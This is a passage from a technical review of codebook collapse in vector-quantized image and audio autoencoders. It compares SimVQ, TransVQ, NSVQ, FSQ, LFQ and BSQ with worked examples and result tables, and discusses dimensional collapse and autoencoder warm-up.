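e_j = μ_z + (σ_z / σ_a) ∘ (a_j − μ_a)

(The paper's formula adds σ_z where it should add μ_z.) In the example, this moves all three codes by 1.6, exactly onto the outputs. The averages for the codes have to cover the whole codebook, because just after the shift only C is selected, and a single vector has a standard deviation of zero. The paper's appendix describes the averages as covering the whole codebook in one place, but only the selected vectors in another.

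Huh and colleagues found that running averages performed slightly better than a trained shift and scale, but they used the trained version for their main results because it was easier to implement and more stable. Their code multiplies the trained shift and scale by a constant, which also multiplies their gradients by that constant. Under plain gradient descent, the constant of 10 they used for AlexNet therefore makes the shared shift and scale change 100 times as fast.

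The table gives accuracy on ImageNet100 with 1,024 codes and a k-means start, with perplexity in brackets.

| Network | Neither remedy | Shared shift and scale | Replacement of dead codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 47.2% (11) | 55.7% (648) | 54.4% (658) |
| ResNet18 | 64.1% (32) | 70.4% (300) | 68.1% (335) |
| Small vision transformer | 48.6% (113) | 52.8% (299) | 54.4% (599) |

Sharing worked about as well as replacement here but was weaker in image reconstruction. On CelebA, it cut the squared error by 25%, compared with 52% for replacement, and reached a perplexity of only 113. Full utilization remained hard to achieve, according to the paper.

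### One linear layer

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Representation Collapse in Vector Quantized Models with One Linear Layer*, share a full matrix instead. Their method, SimVQ, draws a vector b_j for each code from a normal distribution and never changes it. Training adjusts only a square matrix W, and the code vectors are

e_j = W b_j

If code i wins with gradient g, the gradient with respect to W is g b_iᵀ. A step therefore changes W by −ηg b_iᵀ, and multiplying this change by b_j gives the movement of code j:

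Δe_j = −ηg (b_i · b_j)

The first worked example had code vectors (1, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 5), an output at (2, 1) and a learning rate of 0.1. Code 1 won, with gradient (−2, 0). Suppose W starts as the identity matrix, so that each b_j equals its code vector. One step then gives:

| Code | b₁ · b_j | Before | After | Squared distance to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | (1.4, 1) | 1 → 0.36 |
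| 2 | 4 | (4, 0) | (4.8, 0) | 5 → 8.84 |
| 3 | 5 | (0, 5) | (1, 5) | 20 → 17 |

All three codes move right because the winner does, even though this takes code 2 further from the output. A code with a fixed vector of (−1, −1) would move left, because its inner product with b₁ is negative.

If two fixed vectors are orthogonal, their inner product is zero and updating one code doesn't move the other, as in a plain codebook. SimVQ's random vectors are nearly orthogonal. In 128 dimensions, the inner product of such a vector with itself is about 128, while its inner product with another is typically about 11 in magnitude and equally likely to be positive or negative. One update therefore moves a typical unselected code about 9% as far as the selected one, and half the time in the opposite direction. Adam changes the exact distances, but an update to one code still moves the others.

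Each winner in a batch contributes one of these small movements, and they add up. With 65,536 codes in 128 dimensions, the fixed vectors cannot all be orthogonal, and the 16,384 weights in W determine 8.4 million coordinates. Training can therefore stretch and rotate the whole cloud of codes to resemble the cloud of outputs. But if only one code wins, the others can move only along a single line, so sharing works best before the codebook collapses.

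As written, the layer has no bias vector, so it cannot move the codebook's centre if the fixed vectors average zero. A bias vector would add 1 to every inner product and bring back the shift common to all the codes.

Zhu and colleagues freeze the b_j because training them too could bring the original problem back. In a toy experiment with two targets and ten codes, training both W and the b_j moved only the nearest codes and hardly changed W. On ImageNet, however, training both kept all 65,536 codes in use, and rFID was only slightly worse, at 2.31 instead of 2.24.

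The paper's convergence argument assumes that the selected codes are a random sample from the normal distribution. This is reasonable when most codes are in use, but not when a few are selected for nearly every input, so the argument does not prove that SimVQ prevents collapse. The experiments are more persuasive. On ImageNet, SimVQ used all its codes at every codebook size from 1,024 to 262,144, and rFID fell from 3.67 to 1.99 as the codebook grew. In a speech codec, it used 99.4% of 8,192 codes but 95.6% of 262,144, leaving about 11,500 unused. SimVQ can also use all its codes but use them unevenly, as its low perplexity in the comparison by Altun and colleagues showed.

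SimVQ adds almost no overhead to training. After training, a practitioner can compute every W b_j and store the results as an ordinary codebook. *NSVQ* measured peak memory at 34.47 gigabytes for SimVQ and 34.49 for a plain quantizer. Zhu and colleagues claim a significant memory saving because the codebook itself needs no gradients, but those gradients would take up only about 34 megabytes.

### Pretrained features and larger mappings

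VQGAN-LC, another 2024 method, also trains a mapping that turns frozen vectors into code vectors, but its frozen vectors are features extracted from the training images by CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. According to figures Zhu and colleagues quote from its paper, it used 99.9% of 100,000 codes with an rFID of 2.62. Doubling the codebook to 200,000 codes left utilization almost unchanged, but rFID rose slightly, to 2.66.

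Under the SimVQ formula, pretrained features could make codes for similar image content move together. If the projector is linear, codes with similar fixed vectors move in similar ways. Codes with similar CLIP features represent similar image content, whereas similarity between random vectors is accidental. CLIP features also form clusters, unlike vectors drawn from a normal distribution.

Pretrained features seem unnecessary for keeping codes in use, and the shared mapping is probably responsible. The nearest published comparison is between VQGAN-LC and SimVQ on the same autoencoder, with 65,536 codes each. In Zhu and colleagues' test, both used every code, and SimVQ had the better rFID, 2.24 against 2.40. But VQGAN-LC's CLIP features had 768 dimensions and SimVQ's vectors had 128, so the test changed more than the source of the vectors. *NSVQ* lists both methods at 128 dimensions, each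 with full utilization and an rFID of 2.39. A cleaner test would keep VQGAN-LC's projector and replace the features with random vectors that have the same mean and covariance.

The features may still help a generative model. *NSVQ* trained the same diffusion model on both tokenizers and measured FID, which is the same distance as rFID but computed on generated images instead of reconstructions. The FID was 17.98 with VQGAN-LC and 20.11 with SimVQ. This is weak evidence, because each figure comes from one model and 5,000 images, and the two projectors may also differ.

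Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *VAEVQ* that pretrained models add computation and often perform worse when the images differ from their training data, as medical scans do. The projector can correct part of this mismatch. Since random vectors also work, using unsuitable features is more likely to waste effort than to cause dead codes, unless the features are so alike that no projector can spread them out.

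FVQ (2025) uses a larger, more expressive projector than SimVQ and reportedly achieves full utilization. In the *NSVQ* experiments, it reconstructed pixels more accurately than SimVQ, by 0.74 decibels at 128 pixels and 0.70 at 256, but its rFID was slightly worse at both sizes. The larger projector was therefore not clearly better when SimVQ already used every code.

### What a linear map cannot reach

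In February 2026, Lu and colleagues objected that a linear map of a frozen codebook cannot in general reach the k-means solution, in which each code vector is the mean of its outputs. Their example is one-dimensional, so W is a single number w that multiplies each fixed code vector. In the example on the line, the fixed values 0, 1 and 2 become 0, w and 2w. The best choice, w = 1.56, gives codes at 0, 1.56 and 3.11 and an error of 0.17. Code A stays at 0 for any w, but code vectors that moved separately could bring the error to zero.

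The objection is correct, but its practical importance depends on the number of dimensions. SimVQ's codes are essentially random points in a cloud of the right shape. For large codebooks with the same density of codes, random placement makes the squared error larger than that of the best arrangement by a factor of at most

Γ(1 + 2/d)(1 + 2/d)

where d is the number of dimensions and Γ is the gamma function. The factor is 6 in one dimension, about 1.5 in three and 1.01 in 64. It covers only the random placement. If the outputs form separate clusters, a stretched normal cloud also wastes codes in the gaps between them. On the other hand, the encoder is still learning, so it can move its outputs towards the codes that the linear map provides.

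Lu and colleagues' alternative, TransVQ, keeps the frozen codebook but replaces W with a small transformer block. The block treats each code vector as a token and passes all of them through one attention layer and a small feed-forward network. The usual codebook loss updates only the block. Replacing the block with a two-layer network made results slightly worse but training much faster.

The paper says that TransVQ preserves the conditions for convergence to k-means, but its proof assumes that every code vector can move freely. A transformer block is more flexible than a matrix, but training it still moves the codes together, and the proof does not show that training can bring each code to the mean of the encoder outputs assigned to it.

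The team's experiments on CelebA-HQ match the dependence on dimension. The table gives rFID for four methods that all had full utilization. (The paper prints the larger codebook size as 8,912, probably a misprint for 8,192.)

| Method | 3 dimensions, 1,024 codes | 3 dimensions, 8,192 codes | 64 dimensions, 1,024 codes | 64 dimensions, 8,192 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 17.86 | 17.93 | 20.81 | 19.39 |
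| SimVQ | 23.35 | 21.69 | 17.77 | 14.37 |
| TransVQ | 17.82 | 17.35 | 17.60 | 13.70 |
| NS-VQ | 17.86 | 16.89 | 17.44 | 14.01 |

In three dimensions, SimVQ did far worse than even the moving-average codebook, whose vectors can move separately. In 64 dimensions, it beat that codebook and did almost as well as TransVQ. A short ImageNet test with three-dimensional codes fits this pattern less well. After four epochs, TransVQ had an rFID of 0.432 and SimVQ 0.551, but NS-VQ, which doesn't restrict its codes to a linear map, was no better than SimVQ, at 0.561.

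### NS-VQ: losing codes follow nearby outputs

NS-VQ, the other method in Lu and colleagues' February paper, has no shared mapping. It starts from encoder drift and asks how a training step on one input x₁ changes the output for another input x₂. With J for the derivative of an output with respect to the encoder's weights, the change is approximately

−η J(x₂) J(x₁)ᵀ g

where g is now the loss gradient at the output for x₁. The product of the two derivatives, known as the neural tangent kernel, is too expensive to compute for every pair. NS-VQ therefore assumes that outputs close to each other move together, and uses a weight that falls with distance. Each losing code j then moves in proportion to

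w_j (z − e_j), with w_j = exp(−‖z − e_j‖² / 2σ²)

The rule also substitutes a different direction. Following the drift would move a losing code in parallel with the output, but this rule moves it towards the output, which the team found worked better. The rule resembles the neighbourhood updates of self-organizing maps, but defines neighbours by their distance from the input. 2σ² starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% per epoch, so after 40 epochs only codes very close to the input still move much.

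The corresponding loss is

‖sg(z) − e_i‖² + ½ Σ_{j≠i} w_j ‖sg(z) − e_j‖²

Implementations should treat w_j as a constant, which the printed loss does not do. If the gradient also flows through w_j, a code can lower the loss by moving away from the output until its weight vanishes. The gradient then contains the factor 1 − ‖z − e_j‖²/2σ², which is negative for codes whose squared distance from the output exceeds 2σ². With 2σ² = 1, the loss would push a code at squared distance 4 away three times as strongly as the intended rule would pull it in.

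NS-VQ also changes the straight-through estimator so that a small part of the reconstruction gradient reaches the selected code vector, which moves the code in the direction the encoder's output is about to move. The paper does not test the two changes separately, so its results cannot show how much each one contributes.

### NSVQ: the same idea in three stages

The method called NSVQ, without the hyphen, came from the same team in June 2026. In place of w_j it uses the soft assignment from the entropy penalty, written p_ij for output i and code j, and explicitly treats it as a constant:

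L_NS = (1/Nd) Σ_i Σ_{j≠k(i)} sg(p_ij) ‖sg(z_i) − e_j‖²

Here k(i) is the code that output i selects, N is the number of outputs, and d is the number of dimensions. Because the weights for each output sum to 1, the total weight no longer grows with the number of nearby codes. The team multiplies this loss by 0.1 and sets the temperature τ to 0.35.

The loss mainly helps codes that are almost close enough to be selected. In the example on the line, just after the shift, the output at 1.6 gives B a weight of 0.36 but A only 0.0007. NS-VQ would give B 0.70 and A 0.08 in its first epoch. NSVQ therefore also replaces codes that go unused for a whole epoch with slightly noisy copies of active code vectors.

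Training has three stages:

1. The encoder, codebook and decoder train together with a discriminator, using the added loss and replacement. This continues until the commitment loss has gone 10 epochs without reaching a new low, which happened around epoch 50 of 70 on ImageNet.
2. The encoder freezes. For three epochs, the codebook and decoder adapt to its fixed outputs without the discriminator, the added loss or replacement.
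3. The discriminator returns gradually and the decoder learns finer detail, while the encoder stays frozen.

The encoder is trained before it is frozen because the commitment loss must first shape its outputs to suit a codebook. The short second stage lets the codebook and decoder adapt without interference from the discriminator.

The ablations remove parts of this procedure. "Freezing" in the table means stages 2 and 3 unless stated otherwise.

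| Version | ImageNet use | ImageNet rFID | CelebA use | CelebA rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantizer | 1.4% | 3.74 | – | – |
| Freezing only | – | – | 36% | 14.87 |
| Replacement only | – | – | 82% | 15.38 |
| Added loss only | 99.1% | 2.58 | 84% | 14.43 |
| Loss and replacement | 100% | 2.24 | 99% | 14.37 |
| Loss, replacement and freezing, without stage 2 | 99.1% | 2.59 | 88% | 14.20 |
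| Full method | 100% | 2.10 | 99% | 13.42 |

On ImageNet, most of the improvement came with the added loss. On CelebA, freezing the encoder mattered more, lowering rFID from 14.37 to 13.42 without raising utilization. Freezing alone also gave a better rFID than replacement alone, while using fewer than half as many codes. This may be because the decoder no longer has to adapt to a changing encoder.

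Two details weaken the ImageNet ablation. The results for the plain quantizer exactly match those Zhu and colleagues published for a network trained for about 250,000 steps, whereas *NSVQ* reports a budget of 700,700 steps. If *NSVQ* copied that row, some of the apparent benefit of the added loss could come from longer training. The rows for the added loss alone and for freezing without stage 2 also agree to within 0.01 on every measure of image quality, which is surprising for two different training procedures.

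The team also applied the added loss and the freezing schedule to SimVQ. SimVQ's rFID improved from 2.39 to 2.19, with 99.2% of codes in use, so a shared mapping and a direct pull on losing codes can work together. The test doesn't show whether the loss or the schedule was responsible for the improvement. The full NSVQ method took 19% longer per epoch than SimVQ and used 12% more peak memory.

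## Fixed grids in place of learned codebooks

The remedies so far are all meant to keep learned code vectors close to the encoder's outputs. A fixed grid avoids the problem because its code vectors never move and only the encoder adapts. The layer rounds each coordinate of the encoder's output to one of a few fixed values, and every combination of values is a code.

### Finite scalar quantization

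Earlier compression networks had already rounded bounded coordinates in this way. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, proposed the method, FSQ for short, as a direct replacement for the vector-quantized layer in image models. It has four steps:

1. Project the encoder output to a few channels, usually fewer than ten.
2. Bound each channel with a tanh function, so that it can round to only L different integers. L is the channel's number of levels.
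3. Round each channel to the nearest integer.
4. Read the integers as the digits of a single index, and pass the rounded values, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, to the decoder.

For an odd number of levels L, the bounded value of an input z is ½(L − 1) tanh(z). For an even number, it is ½(L − 1) tanh(z + s) − ½, where the small shift s is chosen so that the formula maps an input of zero to zero.

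Mentzer and colleagues recommend levels of 8, 5, 5 and 5 for a codebook of about 1,000 codes. If the four channels receive 0.9, −0.3, 1.5 and 0.1, the layer computes:

| Channel | Levels | Input | Bounded | Rounded | Digit | Place value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.9 | 2.23 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.3 | −0.58 | −1 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.81 | 2 | 4 | 40 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 2 | 200 |

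Each channel's digit is its integer minus the lowest integer in that channel, which is −4 for eight levels and −2 for five. Each place value is the product of the numbers of levels in the channels before it, so the index is 6 × 1 + 1 × 8 + 4 × 40 + 2 × 200 = 574, in a range from 0 to 999. The decoder receives (0.5, −0.5, 1, 0).

The straight-through estimator passes gradients through the rounding step, so FSQ can train the encoder on the reconstruction loss alone, with no codebook loss, commitment loss or restarts. It also stores no codebook, which would take about two million parameters for 4,096 codes of 512 dimensions. Rounding moves a bounded value by at most half a step, so the value stays close to its code. However, the tanh still scales gradients by its derivative. A channel with an input of 3 receives only about 1% of the gradient, so the encoder is slow to bring back an output that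 has moved far into the tail.

### Grids with two levels

Lookup-free quantization, or LFQ, uses only two levels per channel, −1 and 1, so 14 channels give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 codes. *Language Model Beats Diffusion* (2023) introduced it as part of the video tokenizer MAGVIT-v2. The layer takes the sign of each channel and reads the result as a binary number, without computing distances to stored vectors. For example, an output of (0.3, −2, 0.1, 5) becomes (1, −1, 1, 1), whose index is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13.

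LFQ keeps more of the usual training losses than FSQ. LFQ uses only the sign of each channel, so a channel can grow from 5 to 500 without changing the code. MAGVIT-v2 therefore keeps the commitment loss. It also adds the entropy penalty. Without that penalty, LFQ used only 0.8% of its 16,384 codes in a test by Zeng and Shi. With it, *Open-MAGVIT2* (2024) reports full use of 262,144 codes.

Binary spherical quantization, or BSQ, is a variant in which the layer scales the projected output to length 1 before taking signs. Zhao, Xiong and Krähenbühl (2024), in *Image and Video Tokenization with Binary Spherical Quantization*, place the codes at the corners of a cube that fits inside the unit sphere, so each of the L channels becomes −1/√L or 1/√L. The distance between an output and its code is then never more than

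√(2 − 2/√L)

For 14 channels, this limit is 1.21. An output pointing in a random direction would typically be about 0.6 away from its code, so the error is not especially small.

BSQ also reduces the computation needed for the entropy penalty. The diversity term normally requires a sum over every code, or 262,144 terms for 18 channels. Zhao and colleagues instead average each channel's soft assignments over the batch, compute the entropy of each average, and add the results. This can overestimate how evenly the layer uses its codes. For example, if two channels always have the same sign and each is positive half the time, the approximation gives two bits, but the true entropy is one bit because two of the four sign combinations never occur. Zhao and colleagues report that the approximation closely tracks the true entropy in practice.

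### How a grid code goes unused

Unlike a learned code, a grid code has no learned vector that can end up far from the encoder's outputs as they shift during training. Its position is fixed whether or not any input selects it, and the layer selects it whenever an encoder output rounds to it. It also has neighbours one step away in every channel, so a small change in an output that rounds to a neighbour is often enough to select it.

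But a code with a fixed position can still receive no inputs. Zeng and Shi point out that holes in the distribution of encoder outputs leave grid codes unused, and by the usual measure those codes are dead. In the 8, 5, 5, 5 grid, 125 codes go unused if the first channel never reaches its highest level. Dependence between channels also wastes codes and is harder to notice. In LFQ, two channels that always agree halve the number of usable codes, even if each channel is balanced. A practitioner can detect both problems by counting how often each digit occurs, and then how often pairs of digits occur together.

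Levels can also be used unevenly. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *iFSQ*, argue that activations tend to follow a bell curve, so when levels are evenly spaced, the middle ones are used heavily and the outer ones rarely. For simulated normal data and nine levels, they report a utilization of 83.3%. This is close to the entropy efficiency of the levels, which is about 0.83. It cannot be the share of levels in use, because no whole number of levels out of nine gives 83.3%. The simulation leaves out the tanh, which already spreads out the activations crowded in the middle.

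Lin and colleagues replace tanh(z) with 2σ(1.6z) − 1, where σ is the logistic function, to make the bounded values nearly uniform. This improved two measures of reconstruction accuracy on ImageNet, but probably not by making the use of levels more even. Under the paper's rounding rule, the two outer levels cover intervals half as wide as the others, so uniform values do not produce even use. For a channel with standard normal inputs and nine levels, the entropy efficiency is 0.99 with tanh and 0.97 with the replacement. The new function equals tanh(0.8z), so an encoder could learn the same change by shrinking its last layer's weights by a fifth. The improvement may instead come from a better starting scale.

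### The comparison of 2023

Mentzer and colleagues compared FSQ with a learned codebook trained with an entropy penalty, using 128×128 ImageNet images and codebooks of up to 65,536 codes. The learned codebook gave slightly better reconstructions at small sizes, but its quality peaked at 2,048 codes, and larger versions never used more than about 1,024. FSQ used almost all the codes in a grid of 16,384 and more than 32,768 in a grid of 65,536, and its reconstructions kept improving as the grid grew.

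As the grid grew, the quality of pictures from a generative model trained on the codes levelled off at about 4,096 codes, and the codes became harder for the model to predict. But *Language Model Beats Diffusion* reported that with LFQ, both reconstruction and generation improved as the number of codes grew. With a learned codebook, generation got worse beyond a certain size.

FSQ's advantage largely disappears when the learned codebook is small enough, or well enough maintained, to stay in use. The table gives Mentzer and colleagues' results on full tasks, with codebook usage in brackets. The generation models had about 1,000 codes and the others just over 4,000.

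| Task and measure | Learned codebook | FSQ |
|---|---|---|
| Image generation, FID (lower is better) | 4.51 (81%) | 4.53 (100%) |
| Depth estimation, error (lower is better) | 0.468 (99%) | 0.473 (99%) |
| Colouring, FID (lower is better) | 16.90 (100%) | 17.55 (100%) |
| Segmentation, quality (higher is better) | 43.4 (100%) | 43.2 (100%) |
| Segmentation without the photograph as extra input | 39.0 (99%) | 40.2 (99%) |

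The learned codebook in the depth task relied on a rule that replaces unused code vectors with noisy copies of popular ones. Without the rule, codebook usage fell to 0.78% and error rose to 0.490. The strongest practical argument for FSQ is that it achieved nearly the same accuracy as the learned codebook without needing such a rule.

These results compare FSQ with the learned codebooks of 2023. Since then, several learned codebooks, including SimVQ and Wasserstein VQ, have used all or nearly all of their codes at sizes of 65,536 or more, so high usage alone is no longer a reason to prefer a grid.

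### What the grid gives up

Fang and colleagues use rate-distortion analysis to compare the quantization error of vector, product and scalar quantization at an equal number of bits. Vector quantization uses one learned codebook, product quantization splits the vector and gives each part its own codebook, and scalar quantization treats each coordinate separately. FSQ, LFQ and BSQ are scalar methods.

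Every grid of K points is also a possible codebook of K vectors, so the best learned codebook has an error no larger than the best grid's. For the least favourable distributions in d dimensions, Fang and colleagues prove that the lowest achievable error is proportional to d/K^(2/d) for both grids and learned codebooks, though the constants may differ. The learned codebook gains most when the outputs occupy only a thin part of the space.

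Suppose two-dimensional outputs lie evenly along the diagonal of a square from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). A grid with four evenly spaced levels per channel has 16 codes, but only the four on the diagonal are selected, and the mean squared error is 0.042. A learned codebook can place all 16 code vectors along the diagonal, which reduces the error to one sixteenth of that, 0.0026.

An encoder trained together with the grid can avoid much of this loss by spreading its outputs over the whole square. Mentzer and colleagues rely on this when they argue that the encoder and decoder can provide the flexibility that the quantizer lacks. If the outputs filled a four-dimensional box evenly, no other arrangement of a large number of codes could cut the error of the cube-shaped cells by more than about 10%. Perfectly round cells would give that reduction, but they cannot fill space without gaps.

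Fang and colleagues tested the ordering by freezing the encoder of the VAR image tokenizer, replacing its quantizer and retraining the decoder. Each method used 512 symbols per ImageNet image and 65,536 codes per symbol. The table gives the results after retraining.

| Quantizer | Type | Codes in use | Quantization error | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned codebook with distribution matching | Vector | 99.9% | 0.201 | 0.86 |
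| Moving-average codebook | Vector | 65.5% | 0.217 | 0.99 |
| Two moving-average codebooks of 256 codes | Product | 100% | 0.209 | 0.93 |
| BSQ | Scalar | 100% | 0.231 | 1.07 |
| FSQ | Scalar | 100% | 0.272 | 1.23 |
| LFQ | Scalar | 29.8% | 0.279 | 1.30 |
| Plain codebook | Vector | 0.2% | 0.422 | 5.05 |

The moving-average codebook left a third of its codes unused and still beat all three grids. Across the 13 quantizers in the full comparison, rFID had a rank correlation of 0.996 with error but only −0.54 with utilization. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, a codebook with the lowest possible error uses all its codes, but that full use does not ensure a low error. For example, if numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two codes that split them at 0.9 are both used, but their error is about three times that of two codes that split them at 0.5.

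The test is harder on grids than normal training would be because the frozen encoder cannot learn to fill the grid, although a small trainable network in front of each quantizer allows some adjustment. FSQ ran with eight channels of four levels each. Mentzer and colleagues had found that fewer than five levels per channel gave worse results, and they recommended six channels for a codebook of this size. LFQ's low usage may be due to its training, since the listed loss weights include none for an entropy penalty. On two sets of face photographs, its usage was even lower, at 7.2% and 2.9%. Members of the team that ran the test also developed the best learned methods.

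Two results suggest that the learned codebook's lead does not depend entirely on the frozen encoder. In a second test, Fang and colleagues worked directly from the pixels of face photographs, with no pretrained encoder. FSQ had an rFID of 4.54, compared with 3.64 for the best learned codebook. It still beat the moving-average codebook, which used only 4.2% of its codes and had an rFID of 6.51. In *NSVQ*'s ImageNet experiments with jointly trained encoders, FSQ and LFQ used all their codes, but their rFIDs of 2.80 and 2.88 were worse than those of the best learned codebooks.

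Fixed grids, and FSQ in particular, therefore suit networks trained from scratch and practitioners who want to avoid restarts, codebook losses and the settings that come with them. A well-maintained learned codebook is better when the encoder is already fixed, or when a small gain in reconstruction quality justifies the extra work.

### Reading digits instead of codes

Grid codes that share a digit also share a coordinate, which makes the digit a natural candidate for interpretation, whereas codes in a learned codebook have no built-in relation. The 8, 5, 5, 5 grid has 1,000 codes but only 23 digit values, and each value belongs to either 125 or 200 codes. If the digits had stable meanings, a person could interpret a rare code by looking at more common codes that share some of its digits.

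However, the reconstruction loss does not require each digit to have a stable meaning. The decoder receives all the digits together, so the effect of one digit can depend on the others. A property such as brightness could also be spread over several channels.

Mentzer and colleagues tested whether whole codes had meanings in two image models, one with FSQ and one with a learned codebook. They decoded pictures with the same common code at every position, and others from codes drawn at random according to their overall frequency. They also joined the top half of one picture's codes to the bottom half of another's. They found no evidence in either model that a particular code stood for a fixed visual concept, and concluded that the picture depends on combinations of codes and on the decoder's weights.

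These tests changed whole codes, not single digits, so they don't show whether single digits are easier to interpret. Mentzer and colleagues cite a related 2023 paper on disentanglement, which means representing independent properties of the data in separate coordinates. That paper, *Disentanglement via latent quantization* by Hsu and colleagues, gives each channel its own small learned codebook, and a grid with learned values may behave differently from a fixed one.

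To test whether digits can be interpreted separately, a researcher could change one digit while keeping the others fixed, at many positions in many pictures, and check whether the decoded result changes in the same way each time. If the change depended heavily on the other digits, interpreting each digit separately would be misleading, even in a grid that used every code.

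## Checking whether a fully used codebook is a good one

Most remedies so far can bring utilization to or near 100%, but codebooks that use all their codes still differ widely in quality. One likely reason is dimensional collapse, in which every code is in use but the code vectors vary along only a few directions. Neither utilization nor perplexity can detect this.

### Different quality at the same utilization

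The June 2026 paper *NSVQ* compares quantizers on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. Each image becomes 256 codes from a codebook of 65,536 entries (64,000 for FSQ), and the paper reports 70 epochs of training for every method.

| Method | Dimensions | Codes in use | rFID | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorized lookup by angle | 128 | 1.4% | 5.33 | 21.45 |
| Plain VQGAN | 128 | 1.4% | 3.74 | 22.20 |
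| VQGAN with moving average | 128 | 4.5% | 3.23 | 22.89 |
| LFQ | 16 | 100% | 2.88 | 23.60 |
| FSQ | 6 | 100% | 2.80 | 23.63 |
| Factorized lookup by angle | 8 | 100% | 2.63 | 23.79 |
| FVQ | 128 | 100% | 2.43 | 24.81 |
| VQGAN-LC | 128 | 100% | 2.39 | 23.99 |
| SimVQ | 128 | 100% | 2.39 | 24.07 |
| SimVQ with NSVQ's added loss and freezing | 128 | 99.2% | 2.19 | 24.86 |
| NSVQ | 128 | 100% | 2.10 | 25.21 |

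The seven methods with full utilization had rFIDs from 2.10 to 2.88. That spread of 0.78 is almost as large as the 0.86 gap between the worst of them and plain VQGAN. The modified SimVQ left about 500 codes unused but had a better rFID than six of the seven. Utilization doesn't determine quality at the low end either, since the two methods with 1.4% utilization had rFIDs of 3.74 and 5.33.

The team's own method, NSVQ, came first, but its lead may be smaller than the table shows. Zhu and colleagues report an rFID of 2.24 for SimVQ with this codebook size, which would cut NSVQ's lead over SimVQ from 0.29 to 0.14. The plain VQGAN row matches earlier published figures, so it may come from a shorter training run.

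The ranking also depends on the measure. A network that stopped after NSVQ's second stage, which runs without the discriminator, used 97.6% of its codes and had a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.05 decibels, higher than that of any method in the table. Its rFID was 4.02, worse than plain VQGAN's. Without a discriminator, the decoder reproduced pixels more accurately, but its images looked less realistic.

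Better reconstruction may not lead to better generation. In the team's test with a diffusion model, NSVQ did best (FID 16.62), but plain VQGAN (19.57) did slightly better than SimVQ (20.11). With only one model of each kind, a difference that small could be noise. The diffusion model generates vectors, so the test provides little evidence about models that have to predict codes.

### Effective dimension

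Effective dimension measures how many directions a set of vectors varies along. Principal component analysis finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix. The effective dimension is the smallest m for which

(λ₁ + … + λ_m) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d) ≥ 0.99

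where d is the number of dimensions of the vectors.

Suppose the covariance matrix of six-dimensional code vectors has eigenvalues 12, 5, 2.4, 0.5, 0.06 and 0.04, which add up to 20. The first three account for 97% of the variance and the first four for 99.5%, so the effective dimension is 4. If all six eigenvalues were equal, the effective dimension would be 6.

The result depends on the threshold. In this example it would be 3 at 95% and 6 at 99.9%. A direction below the threshold can still matter, because a low-variance detail, such as a thin edge in an image, may be important to a viewer.

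Dead codes can make a codebook's effective dimension misleading. Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, trained VQGAN without the commitment loss, starting from a random codebook of 1,024 codes. The effective dimension was 248 out of 256, but only 3.7% of the codes were in use and the rFID was 161. The effective dimension was high because the dead codes had stayed at their random starting positions, which pointed in all directions. The calculation should therefore leave out dead codes and preferably weight the others by how often the layer selects them.

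The same paper found dimensional collapse in WavTokenizer, an audio tokenizer with 512-dimensional encoder outputs. When trained on read speech with 4,096 codes, WavTokenizer used all of them, but its effective dimension was only 4. *Dimensional Collapse in VQVAEs* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had already found that VQ-VAEs typically end up using 4 to 10 dimensions.

### The water-level argument

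Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse by when quantization starts. Their model has a linear encoder and decoder and normally distributed data, and it replaces the codebook with the best possible quantizer that carries log₂ K bits. The argument has four steps:

1. An autoencoder without a quantizer learns the directions of its data in order of variance. Early in training, the encoder's outputs hardly vary along the weaker directions.
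2. A quantizer with a fixed number of bits does best by spending them on the strongest directions. There is a threshold, the water level D, and a direction with variance λ gets ½ log₂(λ/D) bits if λ is above D and none otherwise. The bits have to add up to log₂ K, which determines D.
3. The decoder receives zero for a direction below the water level, so it cannot learn to use it. In the encoder, the reconstruction gradient pushes the direction to grow while the commitment loss pulls it back towards zero. With β = 1 and equal encoder and decoder weights, the two cancel exactly and the direction stops learning.
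4. The directions above the water level keep growing. Because the number of bits is fixed, the water level rises with them and can cover further directions, which then stop learning too.

Suppose the data has variances 16, 4 and 1 along three directions and the quantizer carries 6 bits, the capacity of a 64-code codebook. If quantization starts early in training, the encoder may have learned only the first direction, part of the second and almost none of the third by then. The table compares this run with one in which the encoder learns all three directions before quantization starts.

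| State | Variances of encoder outputs | Water level | Bits per direction | Quantization error | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, at the switch | 16, 1.5, 0.005 | 0.08 | 3.9, 2.1, 0 | – | – |
| Early start, after training | 16, 4, 0.005 | 0.125 | 3.5, 2.5, 0 | 0.255 | 1.25 |
| Late start | 16, 4, 1 | 0.25 | 3, 2, 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

After an early start, the reconstruction error cannot fall below 1, the variance of the missing direction, however precisely the quantizer represents the other two. The early start still has the lower quantization error, because encoder output with less detail is easier to quantize. Quantization error was a good guide in the tests by Fang and colleagues because they had frozen the encoder. When the encoder can learn, a low quantization error may only mean that the encoder has stopped outputting detail.

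In a simulation with 64 directions, the model settled at 3, 4 and 5 effective dimensions for codebooks of 10, 14 and 18 bits, similar to the numbers in real networks. Making the codebook 256 times as large therefore added only two dimensions.

Replacing dead codes cannot reverse this collapse, because the replacements are copies of encoder outputs or existing code vectors, and both lie in directions the network already uses.

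### Training without the quantizer first

The proposed remedy, autoencoder warm-up, trains the encoder and decoder without a quantizer until the weaker directions have developed, then adds the codebook. The team tested it on VQGAN with 20,000 ImageNet images. All runs in the table started the codebook from k-means, replaced dead codes, and trained for 100,000 steps including warm-up, so a longer warm-up left fewer steps with the quantizer.

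| Codebook size | Warm-up steps | Codes in use | Effective dimension of codebook | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
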